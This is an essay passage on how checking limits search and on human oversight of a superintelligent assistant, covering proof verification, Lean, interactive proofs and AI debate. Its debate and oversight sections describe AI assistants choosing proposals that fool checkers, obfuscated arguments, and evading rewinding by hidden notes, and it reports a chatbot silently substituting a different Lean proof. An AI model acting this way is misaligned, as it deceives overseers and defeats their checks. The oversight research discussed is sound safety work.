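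The proportion of faulty programs also rose with the number of attempts. In the formula it stays constant, because the formula assumes a single task, but Stroebl and colleagues used many. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in mathematics. Automatic marking gave higher scores than human checking, more attempts didn't close the gap, and harder problems produced more false acceptances.

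The models in the programming study are old, and current ones would make fewer of these mistakes. But the cap follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any searcher whose checker sometimes accepts bad candidates. The immortal human would also face the rising error rate, because the problems he was still working on after 10,000 years would be the hard ones.

### Checking the same candidate again

The human can check each candidate several times and accept it only if it passes every time. If the errors are independent, a bad candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing one check, 1 in 100 million of passing two, and 1 in a trillion of passing three. About 999 in 1,000 of the candidates accepted after three checks are then good.

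However, one person's errors are not all independent. The clerk who believes that seven eights are 54 will repeat that error on every check. Suppose a tenth of the immortal human's false acceptances come from blind spots like this one, and the rest are random slips. Then one bad candidate in 100,000 will pass no matter how often he checks it.

| Checks each accepted candidate has passed | Share that are good, if all errors are independent | Share that are good, if a tenth of the errors are blind spots |
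|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | almost all | 1 in 10,000 |

The second check removes nearly all the random slips, and further checks of the same kind catch almost nothing more. The formula gives this limit when f is set to 10^-5, the share of bad candidates that fall into a blind spot.

Someone who thinks time is enough can reply that a person's blind spots change. After another thousand years of study, a man may stop believing a false theorem, and he can then recheck everything he accepted because of it. He would probably make much of his progress this way, but he can't tell how many blind spots are left.

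### The cost of an unaided search

If the checker is reliable, the cost of a search is easy to calculate. When one candidate in a billion is good, the human has to check a billion on average before he finds a good one. If c is the time he needs to write down and check one candidate, the average cost of the whole search is

c / g.

If one candidate in a billion is good and each check takes a minute, the search takes about 1,900 years. If each check takes a day, it takes 2.7 million years. Making checks a thousand times faster saves as much time as making good candidates a thousand times more common, so a better test can help as much as a better theory of which candidates to try. With unlimited time, the search will succeed as long as each check takes a finite amount of time and the proportion of good candidates is above zero.

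An unreliable check can still be useful if the reliable one is slow. Suppose the one-minute check wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000, and a trial that takes a year never does. If one candidate in a billion is good, putting every candidate through the trial would take a billion years on average. If the human uses the quick check first, only about one candidate in 10,000 goes on to the trial, which adds an average of about 53 minutes per candidate. Each candidate then takes about 54 minutes on average, and the whole search takes about 102,000 years.

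## How long mathematical proofs are checked

The slow and reliable way to check a proof is to read it carefully. This takes no laboratory, because everything needed to judge the proof should be on the page. Even so, experts have taken decades to check some proofs, and they still disagree about at least one.

### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

Greengrocers stack oranges in a pyramid that fills about 74% of the space. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no packing of equal spheres fills more. The mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson finished a proof in 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data, because a computer had done much of the work of ruling out other arrangements.

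*Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to check Hales's proof. After four years they said they were 99% sure that it was correct, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts. They couldn't certify all the computer calculations, and an editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

Hales decided to have a computer check his whole proof of the Kepler conjecture. He announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003 and expected it to take about 20 person-years. It finished in August 2014, and the published account has 22 authors. Checking one part, a long list of inequalities, took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The computer check confirmed the conjecture, but Hales had rewritten the argument for the project, so the check did not cover the exact 1998 text that the referees had read.

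### Five hundred papers

In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries that can be performed one after another, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups can't be broken down into smaller groups, roughly as primes can't be factored into smaller whole numbers. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Its proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages in some 500 papers, which about 100 mathematicians published mostly between 1955 and 2004.

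Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on the classification of finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case depended on an unfinished manuscript of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. The theorem was true, so the results that other mathematicians had built on it in the meantime still held.

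Reading 15,000 pages at a page a day takes 41 years. That is a mathematician's whole career, but it is very little time for the immortal human, who also won't retire or die, as the experts on this proof are doing. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a single orderly version of the proof. Its first volume appeared in 1994, after Gorenstein's death, and its tenth in 2023.

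Checking by computer took longer per page. Georges Gonthier and his team spent six years, until 2012, formalizing one early part, a 255-page proof from 1963. At that rate, a team would need about 350 years to formalize 15,000 pages.

### Corollary 3.12

The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c in which the three whole numbers have no common factor. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes that divide any of the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Here c is larger than the product, which is unusual. The conjecture says that for any exponent above 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent.

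In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The papers relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, and few people could follow them. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in March 2018 and concluded that the proof of one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that no small change would repair. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating different objects as the same. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision.

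Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is a difficult case for Christiano's view that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Scholze and Stix identified the exact step they consider flawed, and Mochizuki still denies that anything is wrong with it. However, most number theorists outside his circle agree with Scholze and Stix, so the flaw may be hard to confirm only for people already committed to the theory.

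A presentation by Lean (2026), the group behind a proof-checking program, lists Mochizuki's theory among projects that use the program but doesn't mark it as completed. The dispute about the corollary should end if someone writes out the whole argument and the program accepts it, but if nobody manages this, Mochizuki can still say that they haven't understood him.

### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, argues that a written proof doesn't make mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues have to read the proof, explain it to one another, find simpler versions and use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake would probably cause trouble. Most theorems never get that much attention. The paper cites an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 a year.

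"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued against a plan to prove computer programs correct. It predicted that such proofs would be long, dull and of no other use, so nobody would read or simplify them, and nobody would have good reason to believe them. It also cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis.

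Checking by other mathematicians can work very well. Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Anthropic recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. But many people badly wanted to read that proof. Referees ran out of energy while checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the abc papers remain in dispute.

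Supporters of formal checking reply that a computer checks the last step of a long proof as reliably as the first. They can also accept most of what De Millo and his co-authors say about trust, because the social process can be applied to the checking program instead of to each proof. Thousands of people use the same program, so they tend to find its bugs, and every later proof benefits.

Scholze asked for such a check of a proof he had finished in 2019. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the proof was so complex that he wasn't certain it was correct. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed it with only minor corrections and, according to Lean, did so "without fully understanding the proof".

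### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. The user writes a statement and a proof, using shortcuts for routine steps. A large part of Lean, the elaborator, translates these into a much more basic language and fills in what the user left out. A small part, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step.

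Suppose the statement is "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". In Lean's basic language, a proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second. A proof of the whole statement is a rule that turns any such pair into a proof of "B and A", which it can do by swapping the two items. The kernel checks that the second item of the original pair is a proof of B and the first is a proof of A, so the swapped pair is a proof of "B and A". If the rule left the items in their original order, the kernel would reject it, because the first item would be a proof of A instead of a proof of B.

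The kernel's check doesn't depend on what A and B mean. Turing's clerk could do the same check, and a short proof wouldn't take him long.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis says where a certain function connected with the prime numbers equals zero. The proof has 17 million lines, and the translation that proof-checking programs read fills about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds, using 64 parallel threads. If each thread did a billion steps a second, the check took about 12 trillion steps. A person taking ten seconds per step would need about four million years.

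The immortal human could therefore check this proof by hand, but it would take him more than a million years unless he found a shorter proof or had an ordinary computer, which would check it in minutes.

### A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A proof that Lean accepts can still be wrong if Lean has a bug. The security company Trail of Bits found one in 2026 and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean can calculate a result using its own logic or by running compiled code, which is faster. For a one-byte piece of a text at a position far beyond the end, the logic returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

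The bug was outside Lean's kernel. The fake proof needed an extra axiom that in effect makes Lean trust the compiled code, and Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. The Riemann proof used one of the affected versions of Lean, but Sutherland found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it can't have relied on this bug.

Such a bug would be disastrous for an exhaustive search, though. The fake proof fits in a screenshot, while a genuine Lean proof of the same theorem, which Claude wrote in August 2026, has 13 million lines. Anyone who tried texts in order of length, with a checker that allowed the extra axiom, would find the fake proof before the genuine one.

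Checking a proof with several kernels makes a bug less likely to go unnoticed, particularly if different people wrote the kernels in different programming languages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. Anyone relying on these checkers also has to trust the hardware they run on.

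### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the author meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it means something else. Another program could compare the statement with a second formal version, but a person would have to confirm that version.

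The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it before Alpöge announced his proof. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the function has no proper value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. A reader has to know such conventions to judge whether a formal statement is faithful. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

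Five physicists used a similar division of labour to approve a proof announced by OpenAI, which said a model had solved part of the Yang-Mills problem. The problem is whether the equations behind three of the four known forces have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

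Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at 0. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but the chatbot wrote a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and a user who concluded from this that the original argument was valid would have been wrong.

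### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI said that some of the others could contain errors and promised to correct them quickly. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen more.

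At least 17 manuscripts, a little over 2%, therefore needed attention almost immediately. Nobody knows the true share, because readers can find errors only in the manuscripts they have read. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians on the release, but the group had not endorsed the findings as of October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

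The share with Lean proofs would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. In 2025 the mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising one page of a textbook took days or weeks, even when the computer already had all the concepts on the page. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took eleven days and about six billion tokens of output. Humans wrote none of the Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human effort to formalise a proof of the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

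Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math has since translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. At a week per page, one person would need about 147 years to translate it, so an immortal human could do this without any AI.

### The Navier-Stokes claim

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

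The written proof and the Lean code don't match. Bastounis and his co-authors found that in one place the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to control a result, while the Lean code needs five. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the paper's explanation of it.

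On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

In the same article, the mathematician James Maynard says he is 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof is correct. The Kepler referees needed four years to become that confident, while the Lean check took about a day. But Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of his proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," and compared Alpöge to someone who had taken the right volume from a library of every possible book.

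As of 22 November, the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. It considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). Under these rules, even a computer-certified proof needs mathematicians' acceptance to win the prize.

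### Two hundred terabytes

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof too long for any person to read. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be red. They showed that this is possible for n = 7,824 and impossible for n = 7,825.

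The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A person given such a colouring could check its roughly 9,500 triples, at one a minute, in a week without sleep. Proving that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825 means ruling out more than 10^2,355 colourings. "Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" reduced these to about a trillion cases, which 800 processors checked in two days.

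The full proof takes up 200 terabytes. The researchers compressed it to 68 gigabytes, from which anyone with about 30,000 hours of processor time could rebuild and check it. If a processor does a billion steps a second, the same work would take the clerk about 34 billion years by hand. Other researchers later confirmed the proof with a checker they had formally proved correct.

A much shorter proof may exist, but a short theorem doesn't have to have one. In 1936 Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system of axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. To see how this can happen, take a consistent system S that includes ordinary arithmetic, and this sentence:

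*This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10^100 symbols.*

For a consistent formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's methods make it possible to write the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S of fewer than 10^100 symbols" as a statement about numbers. If it had a proof that short, it would be false, and S could also prove by a finite calculation that the short proof exists. S would then be inconsistent. Since S is consistent, there is no such proof, and the sentence is true. It can also be proved in S, by checking every text of fewer than 10^100 symbols and showing that none of them is a proof of it. But that proof must have at least 10^100 symbols, and a person who writes one symbol a second would write only about 3 × 10^13 in a million years.

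The argument in the last paragraph is far shorter. It assumes that S is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Adding "S is consistent" as a new axiom gives the sentence a short proof, but everyone who uses that proof has to trust the axiom.

Gödel's sentence is artificial, but the logician Harvey Friedman found a more natural example about trees, which are diagrams of points joined by lines without loops. It has a short proof in a strong system. Its shortest proof in ordinary arithmetic has at least as many symbols as the number reached by starting with 1 and replacing each number with 2 raised to that number, 1,000 times. The first four steps give 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth gives a number with 19,729 digits.

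A kernel checks proofs using whatever axioms the user allows, so it can't test whether a new axiom deserves trust. Mathematicians judge axioms by whether they seem plausible and whether their consequences lead to problems, and a superintelligence might be much better at this. A human with unlimited time wouldn't need the new axiom in Friedman's example, since he could write out the long proof. Other statements can't be proved or disproved from the old axioms, so he would have to choose a new axiom himself to settle them.

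## What a superintelligent assistant would change

Until now the immortal human has had to find his own candidates. Suppose he now gets a superintelligent assistant but still decides what to accept, with the same ordinary mind as before. If he accepted whatever the assistant produced, we would no longer be comparing a human with a superintelligence.

The assistant can greatly shorten his work. It can give him ten promising candidates instead of a list of billions. It can also attach a certificate, such as the two prime factors of a 1,000-digit number, or point out flaws in candidates he was about to accept. Finding a bad setting of the railway signal box could take him two million years, but if the assistant names one, he can confirm it in a minute.

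Even yes-or-no answers from the assistant would help. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that, even in very simple settings, an intractable task can become tractable for a language model when a checker decides whether an unfinished text can still lead to an acceptable one. Suppose the assistant does this check each time the human types a character on his 30-key keyboard. He needs at most 30 tries per character, so at one try a second he can reach an acceptable text of 10,000 characters in three and a half days. Without the assistant, he would need a million years to check every text of up to nine characters.

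### The same checker with better candidates

In the exhaustive search, one candidate in a billion was good. With a checker that passed one bad candidate in 10,000, only about one accepted candidate in 100,000 was good.

Now suppose the assistant's proposals are good one time in ten. Out of 100,000 proposals, 10,000 are good, and they all pass. About nine of the 90,000 bad ones pass too. The human therefore accepts 10,009 proposals, and 99.9% of them are good. His checker is no better than before, but it receives far fewer bad candidates for each good one. If each check takes a day, he also finds a good candidate in ten days on average, instead of 2.7 million years.

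This calculation assumes that the assistant's bad proposals are no more likely to fool the human than any other bad candidate. The assumption fails if the assistant chooses proposals because they will pass. If it can predict what the human will accept, it can search through bad candidates itself, about 10,000 for each one that would pass, and show him only the ones that would.

| Share of bad proposals that pass the check | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
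|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% |
| All | 10% |

In the last row the check is useless, because one in ten of the proposals that pass is good, the same share as before he checked. Checking again doesn't help if the assistant has picked proposals whose flaws he can't detect.

This can happen even if the assistant isn't hostile. If people train it by rewarding answers they approve of, a wrong answer that wins their approval gets the same reward as a right one. Barnes and Christiano warn in *Debate update* that when nobody has the correct answer to compare with, training is likely to reward "the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors".

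The human needs a check that rarely accepts a false claim, however cleverly the assistant argues for it. For some questions, such checks exist.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Six points can form a single ring or two separate triangles. Every point has two lines in both cases, but no renaming of the points turns the ring into the triangles, so the two graphs are different. If two graphs differ only in the names of their points, the right renaming is a certificate that they are the same, and anyone can check it by comparing the lines. Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that could show, for every pair of different graphs, that the two differ.

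An assistant with unlimited computing power can still convince the human that two graphs differ. Suppose the human has graphs A and B, with 100 points each. He tosses a coin where the assistant can't see it, and copies A if it lands heads or B if it lands tails. He randomly renames the copy's points, shows it to the assistant and asks which graph he copied.

If A and B are different, the copy matches only one of them, and the assistant can always identify which by trying every renaming. If A and B are the same, any copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the assistant can only guess, and it is right half the time. The probability that a bluff goes undetected is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, after 20 rounds, and about one in a trillion after 40.

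A graph with 100 points has 4,950 pairs of points that might have a line between them. If the human takes ten seconds to copy each pair, a round takes about fourteen hours, and 20 rounds take less than twelve days. If he compared the graphs himself by trying every renaming, he could have to go through about 9 × 10^157 of them, although much faster methods exist.

Greater intelligence doesn't help the assistant bluff, because the copy contains no information about the coin. But the human has to make sure of this. If he picks heads or tails in his head instead of tossing a coin, a superintelligence might predict his choices. It might also notice if he always draws the lines of A in a certain order.

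### What a prover can prove

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a checker of a claim by answering questions, which the checker may choose at random. The prover can have unlimited computing power, but the checker must be efficient. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can convince the checker of every true "yes" but has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

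*Lecture Notes 22* dates the graph proof to 1987 and credits it to Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. In December 1989 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. This means that a prover can convince an efficient checker of the answer to exactly those questions that someone could settle with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. For example, the assistant could convince the human that the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of turns, without the human having to play out every line.

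The easier half of the theorem to prove is that every question in IP is also in PSPACE. The human can go through every possible conversation on paper. At each of the prover's turns, he picks the reply most likely to convince the checker, and at each of the checker's coin tosses, he averages the chances for the two outcomes. This lets him calculate the best chance any prover could have of convincing the checker. The answer is yes if that chance is high and no if it is low.

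With unlimited time, he could therefore answer all these questions alone, and the prover would only save him time. If he has only a million years, the prover can help him settle questions he would otherwise never settle.

The theorem is also limited to problems with an exact mathematical statement, because the checker's questions depend on how the problem is built up from simple steps. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that it doesn't carry over to tasks that depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether every passage of a long contract is acceptable. Nobody can write down the steps by which a lawyer decides that.

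### Two debaters and one judge

Adding a second AI is one way round this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AIs to win a game in which they receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that a faster service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches, hotels or other destinations, because neither debater thinks they would change the decision.

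Debate can also settle questions that would take the judge far too long alone. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After about 20 rounds they reach a single number that Alice has misclassified. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime, which takes at most 168 divisions.

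The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob gives the position of one step he thinks is wrong. If the computation has a billion steps, each producing a 0 or a 1, the position takes 30 bits. The judge reads the position, the step's result and its two inputs, which makes 33 bits in all. At ten seconds a bit, this takes him less than six minutes, while doing the computation by hand would take him 317 years.

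Irving and colleagues showed that, with the best possible play, debate can answer every question in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the answer depends on human judgement. But debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where this is true. Chen and colleagues add that the two AIs need equal abilities and one of them has to be truthful. If the human doesn't trust any superintelligence, adding a second one doesn't obviously help.

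### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate in which people argued, mostly about physics problems, before human judges. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was more convenient. Their remedy for AI debaters was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that its opponent could question a copy that didn't know what was said later.

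Researchers studying debate had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

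Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that quick tests show isn't prime. In a slightly simplified version, a dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could tell which one for any X could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They found the obfuscated arguments about physics much harder to tell from honest ones.

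Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake, and he must check 990 steps to have a 99% chance. If at least 100 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be false, 44 random checks give him a 99% chance of finding a mistake whenever it is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or its conclusion would still hold despite a few.

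With unlimited time, the immortal human can check any finite argument, provided he can judge each step correctly. At one step a minute, he can check 500 billion steps in a million years. But the assistant may know something that it can't break down into steps he can follow. Barnes and Christiano think human experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check.

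### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one of Bob's probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If she can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, Bob wins.

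In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden mistake, Bob can give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she can't show that any of Bob's numbers is unreasonable.

However, an honest Alice may lose under this method with an equally long argument that contains no mistakes. Each of Bob's probabilities is then too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for her to exploit. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. In software, for example, she might supply enough tests to show that a program probably works, even if Bob doubts each one.

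An honest Bob can still defeat unstable false arguments on average, without needing much more computation than Alice. The method therefore rejects some true claims but is designed not to accept false ones. In the earlier calculation of false acceptances, rejecting good candidates was the less harmful mistake. But some correct arguments may have no stable version, and the human would then have to do without them or check every step. According to a July 2026 revision, an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability.

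### Spot checks and small experiments

Robust arguments also remove the need for the second debater. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million human judgements, but would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. The assistant writes down an answer for each judgement and gives an interactive proof that the conclusion follows from those answers. The proof is exact mathematics, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the conclusion is false, more than 1% of the answers must be wrong, so a human who makes about 460 randomly chosen judgements himself has a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer.

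Chen and colleagues use this idea in their proofs with a single prover. They suggest making human judgements more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works only if the conclusion can survive some errors. If a single missed clause can ruin a contract, the human still has to read every clause.

An assistant might also adjust its answers once it knows which ones the human is checking. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restoring the assistant to a saved state before each question, so that its answer can't depend on the other questions. The protection fails if the assistant can keep notes somewhere the rewinding doesn't reach.

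Guan and colleagues tested the method with a simple program as the judge. The program tries to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels of its image. They built computations that used between 256 and about 67 million of the program's answers and could tolerate some wrong ones. Across this range, the checker consulted the program a median of about 76 times. With more than about seven million answers, checking took less time than doing the whole computation, and at the largest size it took an eighth as long. These times exclude a preparation step that the checker has to do once for each computation.

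Irving and colleagues used the same kind of judge in 2018 to test debate itself. When two AIs competed to convince the judging program by revealing pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about their colour, whereas an AI that argues in words can make false statements.

Both experiments show that a weak judge can learn a lot from a few well-chosen checks. They provide only limited evidence about people, because recognising digits is much simpler than following an argument, and people, unlike the program, have opinions that a debater can flatter. Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, these experiments show some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions.

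### Code review at one company

Software companies already have assistants that produce candidates faster than people can check them. Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

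*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there across 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the end. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment as before.

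The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if human review had been all that kept bad code out. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%.

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden costs. The AI reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, or the human reviews may not have been catching many. The damage may also not have shown up yet. A steady merge rate is poor evidence of quality when the reviewers have become more lenient, and the other measures miss defects that take months to cause trouble.

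They also considered whether developers were simply chasing the target, since a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. Developers could easily have done this by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The developers did produce more code, though nobody measured how useful it was.

At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests by AI agents were merged faster than human ones on average, perhaps because they were smaller in scope. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review.

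*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

### The cost of human checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of the same imbalance. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. The most dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company can profit from using the unchecked results while other people bear some of the risk.

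The paper also warns that using one AI to check another can create false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots. The software company relied on AI reviewers, and its figures so far neither confirm nor refute the warning. The model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how quickly the gap between the two costs is growing.

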